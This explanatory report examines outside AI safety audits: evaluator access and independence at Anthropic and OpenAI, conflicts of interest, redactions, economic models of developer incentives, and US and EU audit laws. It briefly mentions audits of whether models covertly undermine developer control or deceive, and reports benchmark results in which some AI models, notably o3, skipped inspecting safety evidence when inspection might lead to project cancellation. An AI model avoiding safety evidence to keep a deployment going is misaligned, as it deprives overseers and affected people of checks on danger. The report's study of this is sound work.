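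The term "independent evaluator" can cover very different arrangements, even within one company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

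OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research is assessing whether models covertly undermine their developers' control. Transluce is assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The next table compares these two agreements to Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
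|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models, periods and claims | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague, outside the restricted categories | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo Research can suggest others | Only researchers approved by OpenAI, according to Mother Jones |
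| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything beyond the agreed material |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

In its study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, METR can set its own priorities and examine samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a preliminary agreement on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October.

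Goodfire will analyse models mainly for the company's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. This work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to supplying expertise than to checking the company's claims. An outsider deciding whether to trust a release should give this work less weight than an assessment written for the public.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages.

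Access to people matters because auditors may not know which documents to ask for. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is the same as giving it none, because it can't get anything done either way. Under Apollo Research's terms, assessors approached by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern might therefore say nothing.

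OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a set process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models most important for judging safety claims.

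Both sides can be partly right. A team checking one narrow claim may need access to only a few models and the people who trained them. The same access would be inadequate for finding dangers nobody at the company has thought of. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work itself, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. That seems the fairest reading, since employees don't normally need approval for each colleague they talk to.

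Anthropic's terms are closer to the open letter's conditions, but they don't meet all of them. The letter allows exceptions to protect customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had only one organisation in its highest tier, while the letter asks for several.

Six evaluators are also very few for a company of this kind. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a small team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate, with decades of experience behind them. The article also quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who welcomes the arrangement and hopes other developers will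 copy it. Krell would rather have the six evaluators than none, but he would treat their findings as pilot results.

### Familiarity and independence

Auditors who work inside a company may see more but become less willing to criticise it. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays come to see employees almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

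Embedding an auditor in the company could make it less candid, which could cancel much of the benefit of better access. Suppose an outside auditor has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a danger and a 90 per cent chance of candidly reporting what it finds. Embedding it raises the chance of detection to 80 per cent but lowers the chance of candour to 70 per cent. The probability that it detects and reports the danger rises only from 54 to 56 per cent. Nobody has measured these effects for AI auditors, so the real net benefit could be much larger or smaller than in this example, or even negative.

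An audit team that stays with a developer for years may become too close to it. Companies can reduce this risk by replacing auditors regularly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recommend this for assessors who work with a single company, as British rules require for auditors of listed companies. The drawback is that each new team has to learn how the developer works. Rotation would achieve little for a short project such as Transluce's six weeks.

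### Money and other conflicts of interest

A fee is the most obvious conflict of interest, and some assessors refuse one. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for their pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also took no payment for an assessment of Anthropic in the autumn, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

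An auditor that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. Factories in Gujarat could reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, and AI developers can reward one with further access, which a non-profit may need as much as a commercial firm needs fees. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. A reader commented beneath the report that companies could leave the process silently, and that METR left out unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions, but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and the public.

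Shares and jobs can create stronger conflicts than fees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that specialists who used to work for AI companies may still own shares they can't yet sell, and that others may hope to join a company they are assessing. A developer may also want to buy its auditor. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an offer that large shows why disclosing fees is not enough. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

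The developer's choice of auditor is harder to fix. According to NDTV, experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable, given the harm a leak could do. But a developer could also use screening to exclude a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference unless the developer published its reasons.

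### Who controls the report?

Control over publication affects outsiders more than the developer, which can read the full findings. Reuters reported in the week of the METR announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic now says it cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

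At OpenAI, Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal.

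Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those models may pose some of the most serious risks, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can also raise disputes about its access with the committee. The committee will therefore be much better able than the public to judge how reliable the work is.

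OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense if the report would teach criminals how to defeat a safeguard. But if the product is already on sale, the delay also keeps customers from learning that it is unsafe. The open letter addresses this by allowing redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

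METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much redaction can matter even when the auditor is free to state its conclusions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

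METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the assessment was separate from the company's embedded evaluator programme, so its redactions do not show how the October terms will work.

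His argument has some merit, but withholding the evidence makes it harder for readers to trust a pass. In the running example, someone with a prior of 10 per cent must start out about 70 per cent confident in the auditor for a pass to justify release. Readers who can't see the evidence must get that confidence from the auditor's past work, its independence or a second auditor with access to the same material. A second auditor could check the reasoning without making the evidence public, but any error in the records would affect both audits.

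### Separating auditors from the companies they audit

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they published the proposal in July 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each, comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Philanthropists could add to the fund, but their support alone has been unpredictable and insufficient.

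The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would provide the initial money. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor and which methods are acceptable. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

As in the Gujarat experiment, such a fund would pay auditors centrally, and the audited company would not control which auditor it got. The fund could add back-checks by paying a second team to repeat a random sample of tests, or by sending auditors models with planted dangers. It could also spread the cost of checking auditors over many releases, which would help developers that commission only a few audits a year.

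Developers would provide most of the fund's money, and might still use that influence to favour lenient auditors. They could also refuse to admit auditors they disliked, or give them too little access. A central fund can protect auditors from losing income over an unwelcome finding, but it can't by itself guarantee them the access they need.

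## Why do developers and society reach different answers?

A reliable auditor is no use if the developer doesn't want an audit. A developer may reason correctly from the same estimates as everyone else and still turn down an audit that would be worth 64.5 to society, mainly because most of the harm from a dangerous system falls on other people.

### Harm to outsiders

So far, we have assumed that the developer and society both lose 1,900. But a company may never have to compensate the victims of a cyber attack that its model made possible. Suppose it bears only 5 per cent of the loss, or 95. All the other figures stay the same, and the prior is 5 per cent.

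| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a dangerous release | 1,900 | 95 |
| Value of releasing untested | 0 | 90.25 |
| Value of testing first | 64.5 | 82.55 |
| Release threshold | 5% | 51.3% |
| Testing range | 0.8% to 18.7% | 14% to 80.7% |

The developer is better off by 7.7 if it skips the audit. With an audit, it saves only 3.8 on average by catching dangerous systems, but loses 9.5 to false alarms and spends 2 on the audit itself.

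Even if someone else paid for the audit, the developer would prefer to release a flagged system, because a flag raises the probability of danger to only 29.6 per cent, far below the developer's threshold of 51.3 per cent. No audit result could therefore change its decision. A rule that requires an audit but leaves the release decision to the developer may achieve very little.

At a prior of 5 per cent, the developer would have to bear about 15 per cent of the loss before it would want the audit and act on the result. That share rises to 39 per cent at a prior of 2 per cent, and to 78 per cent at a prior of 1 per cent. So the safer a system seems, the more of the loss the developer has to bear before its interests match society's.

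Sometimes the developer wants an audit that would harm society. If the prior probability that a system is dangerous is 60 per cent, the developer would hold it back without an audit. With an audit, it would release any system that passed, although a quarter of those would be dangerous. The audit would be worth 22.6 to the developer and would leave society worse off by 194.

### Optimism, competition and unwelcome knowledge

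A developer may also think its system is safer than other people do. Even if it bore the whole loss of 1,900, it would release the system untested if it put the probability of danger at 0.5 per cent.

Moderate optimism can also lead a developer to skip testing when it bears only part of the loss. The benefit to the developer of catching a dangerous system depends on the probability of danger multiplied by the loss it would bear. A developer should test if it bears 30 per cent of the loss and agrees with society's prior of 5 per cent, or if it bears the whole loss but puts the probability at 2 per cent. It should not test if it bears 30 per cent of the loss and puts the probability at 2 per cent.

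Developers know their own systems best, so their low estimate of the risk may be correct. But people who think a technology is too dangerous are less likely to build it, and if several companies could release similar systems, the most optimistic one will tend to release first.

Competition can lead developers to skip tests they would otherwise run. Suppose two developers each bear a loss of 500 from a dangerous release. Without a rival, testing is worth 78.5 to each and releasing untested is worth 70, so both would test. Suppose also that a developer that skips the test while its rival tests takes 15 of the rival's revenue. If the rival tests, skipping is then worth 85 and testing 78.5. If the rival skips, skipping is worth 70 and testing 63.5. Each developer therefore skips the test whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both tested. A rule requiring both to test would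 help them as well as the public.

The legal consequences of a warning can also make an audit unattractive. Suppose the developer has to pay the full 1,900 if it releases a dangerous system after a warning, but only 95 if it releases one without a warning. It would then hold every flagged system, and the audit would be worth the 82.55 in the table. Releasing without an audit would be worth 90.25, so the developer would have a reason to avoid warnings even though it would act on any it received. Courts could remove that reason by treating a failure to test as seriously as a failure to act on the result. Releasing untested would then be worth nothing to the developer, and it would commission the audit.

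### Customers, insurers and reputation

Some developers commission audits without any legal duty, because other people reward them for it or would punish them after an accident.

Customers may pay more for a system that has passed an audit. In the example, a premium of about 9 is enough to make the developer want an audit if the result is public and nobody will buy a flagged system. If the developer can keep a flag secret, a premium of 2.3 is enough, since it can collect the premium after a pass and release the system anyway after a flag. Customers would then see more audits, but these would not keep dangerous systems off the market.

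Secrecy also lets a developer shop for a favourable result. If it commissions three independent audits and publishes only a pass, a dangerous system has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one. Customers who see a single pass will think the probability of danger is 1.2 per cent, when it is 2.5 per cent. Developers could prevent suspicion of this by announcing each audit before it starts, so that outsiders would notice if a report never appeared.

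An insurer's discount for an audited system depends on how much the developer might have to pay for harm. If the developer is liable for 95, the fair price of cover is 4.75 without an audit and 1.1 if the system passes one. That saving is too small to make up for the false alarms. If the developer is liable for 1,900, a pass lowers the price from 95 to 22. Insurance can therefore give a developer an early, visible reason to test, but only where the law already makes the developer liable for the harm.

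A developer's fear for its reputation has a similar effect. If a disaster would cost the developer a further 193 in lost business, it should commission the audit. This works best for sudden disasters that the public can trace to one product. It does little about gradual harms to which many companies' systems contribute, such as a loss of skills.

### A model of trial releases

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses what a regulator should do about harm to outsiders when the regulator and the developer disagree about the risk. The model has one developer, many identical households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or run a trial with a limited number of users. If the trial produces information, everyone sees it before the second period, when the developer releases the system widely or withdraws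 it.

Each user gains *u* from the system but may suffer harm *i*. Each user also causes harm *e* to each of the *N* households. The developer charges users as much as they are willing to pay, so it considers *u* and any harm users expect to suffer themselves. Harm to outsiders affects the developer only as much as it affects one household, or not at all. In the model, the developer is also at least as optimistic as society about both kinds of harm.

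When society expects the harm from an immediate release to exceed the benefit, the best size for the trial depends on a ratio of information benefit to cost:

Λ = [β / (1 − β)] × E[max(*u* − *i*₂ − *Ne*₂, 0)] / (*i*₁ + *Ne*₁ − *u*)

The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the harm expected before and after the trial, and β is the weight on the second period. The full formula also counts the developer's own share of the harm. The numerator is society's expected gain per user from releasing the system later only if the trial goes well. The denominator is the expected net harm from letting one more person use it now. The trial should grow until the information from one more user is worth no more than the harm that user is likely to cause.

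For example, suppose both periods count equally. Society expects a net harm of 5 per user during the trial and a 20 per cent chance that good results will lead to a release worth 10 per user, so its ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. The developer expects a net harm of only 2.5 and a 30 per cent chance of that release, so its ratio is 3/2.5, or 1.2. If the chance of learning something equals the square root of the share of the population in the trial, society wants to include 4 per cent of the population and the developer wants to include 36 per cent.

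In this model, the developer runs trials that are too large, whereas in the running example it commissions too few audits. Both happen because the developer doesn't fully account for effects on outsiders. A trial exposes outsiders to harm, most of which the developer ignores. An audit takes time and reduces the developer's sales, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders. The developer in the model can also test too little. At moderate levels of risk, it releases the system to everyone when society would prefer a trial.

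Guerreiro and colleagues first issued the paper in 2023. They recall that many people initially found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about the risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of what their model predicts. The release shows that a developer may hold back voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that the motive is to learn about those risks, since a company might also restrict a release to protect its reputation or to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals.

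### Why liability depends on shared beliefs

The standard economic remedy for harm to outsiders is to make whoever causes it pay. Guerreiro and colleagues show that if the developer and society agree about the risks, charging the developer for the actual harm afterwards leads it to make the best choice at every stage. In the running example, a developer that must pay the full 1,900 faces the same calculation as society and commissions the audit.

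The remedy fails if the developer is more optimistic than society, because the developer then expects to pay less than society expects to lose. At a prior of 5 per cent, society's expected loss from an untested release is 95. A developer that puts the probability of danger at 0.5 per cent expects to pay only 9.5, so it releases the system untested.

Higher damages could correct for this if courts knew what the developer believed. A developer that puts the danger at 0.5 per cent would test if damages were about 1.6 times the harm, while one that puts it at 0.05 per cent would test only if they were about 16 times the harm. A developer that saw no danger would never test. But if damages were doubled for everyone, a developer that shared society's estimate of 15 per cent would drop its system, although society would want it tested.

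Liability has other weaknesses. Victims may not be able to prove which system harmed them, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example would go bankrupt after paying 200, it would skip the audit at a prior of 5 per cent even if it agreed with society about the danger.

A regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. In the model, this would lead to the right decision in the second period but not in the first, because the optimistic developer still expects more from a trial and makes it too large. A charge that corrected for this would have to depend on the developer's beliefs, and developers would then understate their optimism to pay less.

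This objection to charges is less serious for an audit than for a trial release, because a larger audit doesn't expose more of the public. In the example, the regulator could charge 95 for releasing an untested system, 22 after a pass and 563 after a flag. Even a developer that put the danger at 0.5 per cent and paid nothing for later harm would then commission the audit and hold the system if the auditor flagged it. The regulator would need to trust the auditor and estimate the loss reasonably well, but not to know what the developer believed.

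### Permission in two steps

Guerreiro and colleagues favour direct control of releases. The regulator first decides whether to permit full release or require a trial with a maximum number of users. After seeing the trial results, it either approves the system or has it withdrawn. It can make both decisions using only its own estimates. Every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the regulator would allow, so they all run a trial of the permitted size, however optimistic they are.

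In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome. It still works when companies can't pay for all the harm they cause, and when users overlook harm to themselves, for instance because they enjoy a product that gradually weakens their skills. Overlooking this harm widens the gap between developer and society, since users will pay full price for something that is bad for them.

However, the model uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate outcomes, so the result depends on the regulator being right. If the optimistic developer is right, the policy wastes money. In the running example, requiring an audit when the true probability of danger is 0.5 per cent loses about 4, while releasing untested when it is 5 per cent loses 64.5. A regulator that is unsure who is right therefore has good reason to require an audit. The case for a ban is weaker, because blocking a system with a 0.5 per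 cent chance of danger loses 90.

Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability may work better when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides roughly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. They also warn that large companies may influence the regulator and that high compliance costs could discourage innovation. In their model, developers collect the whole benefit of their products. In practice, users keep some of it, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm might be too cautious.

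Three other simplifications limit what the model can say about audits:

- The information comes from users, so learning always exposes the public to some harm. A good audit can find a danger before anyone outside the company uses the system.
- Trials have no fixed cost. Since the first few users are very informative in the model, even a very risky system deserves a small trial. With a fixed cost, some systems would deserve neither a release nor a trial, just as the running example has an upper limit on the priors that justify testing.
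- If nobody can reverse a release, the model reduces to a single decision to permit or forbid it. An audit is still possible then, and may be especially valuable, as it is before a developer publishes a model's weights.

The earlier models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman leave out private disagreement between developers and regulators, so they can't show whether liability or required trials would work better.

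### People who prefer not to know

All these calculations assume that a decision-maker seeks information when it is worth having. Experiments suggest that people sometimes avoid information, even when it is free, because it might oblige them to act.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked participants to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. When participants could see both amounts, 74 per cent chose the equal split. In another version, the stranger's payments were hidden, and there was an even chance that the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Participants could reveal the payments for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. When the hidden payments were the same as in the first version, only 37 per cent chose the equal split.

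Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether participants had simply avoided an extra click. Their own participants had to open one of two folders, so looking and not looking took the same effort. The share who chose the equal split still fell, from 78 to 22 per cent, and 53 per cent chose not to look. The study had only 54 participants, but the basic finding has held up in larger samples. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others.

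Selfishness probably explains only part of this. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, had participants divide money in several situations. When the choice was between themselves and a charity, about 23 per cent chose not to see what the charity would get. When the choice was between two charities and they had nothing to gain, about 20 per cent still did not look. Even when looking could not reveal any conflict between the charities' interests, 13 per cent did not look. Apparently, some people dislike difficult choices and others do not pay attention.

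These findings come from small decisions by individuals. Companies have lawyers, committees and much more at stake, so the findings don't show how often companies avoid audits. But they suggest that a missing audit is not proof of bad faith. They also support making audits the normal procedure, because that would help with inattention and reluctance as well as self-interest.

### AI models that choose whether to look

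*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests AI models on similar choices. In its benchmark, SAFE, a model decides whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The instructions vary the chance that an inspection will reveal a problem, how serious the problem could be, and the cost of inspecting.

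The table shows how often each model inspected the evidence. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 50 scenarios, in which every model always inspected the evidence when doing so was free and created no obligations.

| Model | Overall | Negligible to high severity | 10% to 70% chance of a problem | When looking cost 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Stayed near 100% | 72% |
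| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% | 18% |

Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 per cent increased how often the models inspected by at most 21 percentage points, although they nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value. If every problem caused a failure and every inspection found it, inspecting would be worth up to 15 points at a 10 per cent chance and up to 105 points at 70 per cent. A model should then give up 30 or 60 points to inspect at 70 per cent but not at 10 per cent. However, the chance of a problem should matter much less when the problem is negligible, as it was in some scenarios, so the small increase doesn't show exactly how far the models were from the best policy.

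People in the earlier experiments avoided evidence because it would oblige them to act, but most of the models did not seem to avoid it for that reason. When inspection was free but might lead to extra duties and cancellation of the project, o3 inspected in only 40 per cent of cases. When the duties remained but cancellation was no longer a risk, it inspected in 86 per cent, so the threat of cancellation had reduced inspection more than the duties had. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always inspected in both conditions.

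In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios about working with unreliable partners. They specified every probability and cost, and compared the models' choices with a calculated optimum. In 74 scenarios, the model could first pay to test one of two partners. Testing was worth its cost in 42 of these.

Six of the seven models repeatedly bought tests they did not need. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of 42. But current systems can do the task, since the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the optimal choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

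How a scenario presented the information also mattered. In seven pairs of scenarios, a model could learn about a partner either by buying an audit or by dividing the work in a way that revealed how well the partner performed. Sonnet 5 bought the audit every time but never chose the informative division of work. Better information did not reliably lead to better choices. In 24 scenarios about topics such as contracts and disclosure, Chu and Huang also told the models exactly how likely their partners were to be reliable, given the evidence so far. With this help, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

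Because the researchers supply the probabilities and costs, tasks like these can test how a decision-maker chooses separately from how well it estimates. They can't show whether a model would estimate those figures well in a real release, or whether a company would commission an audit against its own interest. They are most useful to a developer that plans to let AI agents decide which checks to run, because it can see beforehand whether an agent orders useless tests or skips valuable ones.

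## When do laws and agreements require an outside audit?

At the end of 2026, few laws or agreements required developers to commission outside audits. The European Union has a code of practice under which outsiders test the riskiest models, but it binds only the developers that sign it. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but these will examine a developer's practices and need not include testing any model. The other measures in the table regulate auditors, require developers to publish information, or are voluntary pledges.

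| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers an outside audit | Must it precede release? | Exemptions | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The risk assessment of a model | Normally | Model similarly safe to one already assessed; no qualified evaluator available | Developer revises its risk estimate; European Commission can intervene |
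| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the most advanced models | Nothing | No | None needed | Not applicable |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models | Nothing | No | None needed | Not applicable |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers of the most advanced models with revenue above $500 million | The calendar, once a year | No | Compliance with an equivalent federal rule | Developer publishes a redacted report; fines possible |
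| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Auditors that want state designation | Nothing | No | None needed | A court may consider the audit in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Auditors that check compliance with state law | Nothing | No | Some duties don't apply to accountants who follow their own professional rules | Auditor reports the faults to the developer |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | The companies' own pledge | No legal duty | None needed | No legal penalty |

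### The European code

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which they can fulfil by following the Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

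Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, with two exceptions. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise it must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, a level of access few outside evaluators have ever had.

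A bad result doesn't automatically stop a release. Signatories commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each risk, based partly on the evaluation, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission can then request information, get access to a model or have it recalled, under powers that began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

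The same overview notes that a developer may ignore the Code and show in some other way that it obeys the Act. This is why NPR says European law recommends outside evaluation but does not require it.

### The American laws

California's SB 53 was the model for the New York and Illinois laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three have closely matching definitions and thresholds. The California and New York laws make developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither requires an independent audit.

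California's SB 53 assumes that AI companies know most about their own technology, so the law should let them design their safety practices and make them publish the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, adds that government bodies should check the companies' claims. It warns that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

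Illinois went further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly audit of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

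The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The plan must explain, among other things, how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and handles the risks of using models internally. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, and reports any important departures from the requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

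The Act does not require a developer to hold back a model after a bad audit report. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the developer's own plan.

The Act could still indirectly lead to outside tests before release. If a developer promises in its plan to have every new model tested by an outsider, it has to keep that promise, and the yearly auditor should notice if it doesn't. But the developer writes the plan and can promise less. It must also publish a report with each new model summarising how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could meet that duty by reporting that there were none.

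California's two newer laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from a system, an audit under these standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it, which gives developers a modest reason to commission an audit.

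The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of compliance with state law must register first. Auditors must not review their own work, and their reports must list anything they were supposed to assess but didn't, along with any gaps in their access. These disclosures would help readers judge how much weight to give a pass. Registration is weak evidence of competence, since auditors describe their own methods and the state declares that it endorses none of them.

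The White House Accord is looser still. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could reasonably claim to have kept this promise by having its procedures reviewed once a year, without letting anyone test a model before release.

Other states may follow. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

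### How well do the triggers fit?

In the running example, an audit is worth having if the probability of danger is between 0.8 and 18.7 per cent. Those limits depend on how large the loss could be and whether the developer can withdraw the system. Revenue, training compute and calendar dates are much easier for a regulator to check than these three factors, but are only loosely related to them.

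A company's revenue mainly indicates whether it can afford an audit. The Illinois requirement would not apply to a company with $400 million in revenue, even if it published the weights of a dangerous model. A larger company needs an audit even in a year when it releases nothing new.

Training compute is a better guide, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But the probability of danger also depends on what the developer trained the model to do and how good its safeguards are. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous models over time. The Illinois threshold is ten times the European one, and neither comes from an estimate of *p* or *L*.

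Yearly audits are not tied to releases. If a developer releases models evenly through the year, the average model will have been available for about six months when the next audit begins. For published weights, that is too late to prevent anything. The Illinois definition of deployment also treats publishing a model's weights the same as hosting it, although in the earlier example an audit was worth 64.5 for published weights and slightly less than zero for a hosted model.

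The European exception for similar models matches the calculation most closely. Suppose a model had a 5 per cent prior probability of being dangerous, and passing the usual test lowered it to 1.2 per cent. If a new model is so similar that it has the same 1.2 per cent probability, a fresh test with independent errors would be only about 6 better than releasing it untested. The exception's weak point is that developers show similarity partly through benchmark scores, and two models can score alike on programming problems but differ in how often they deceive people.

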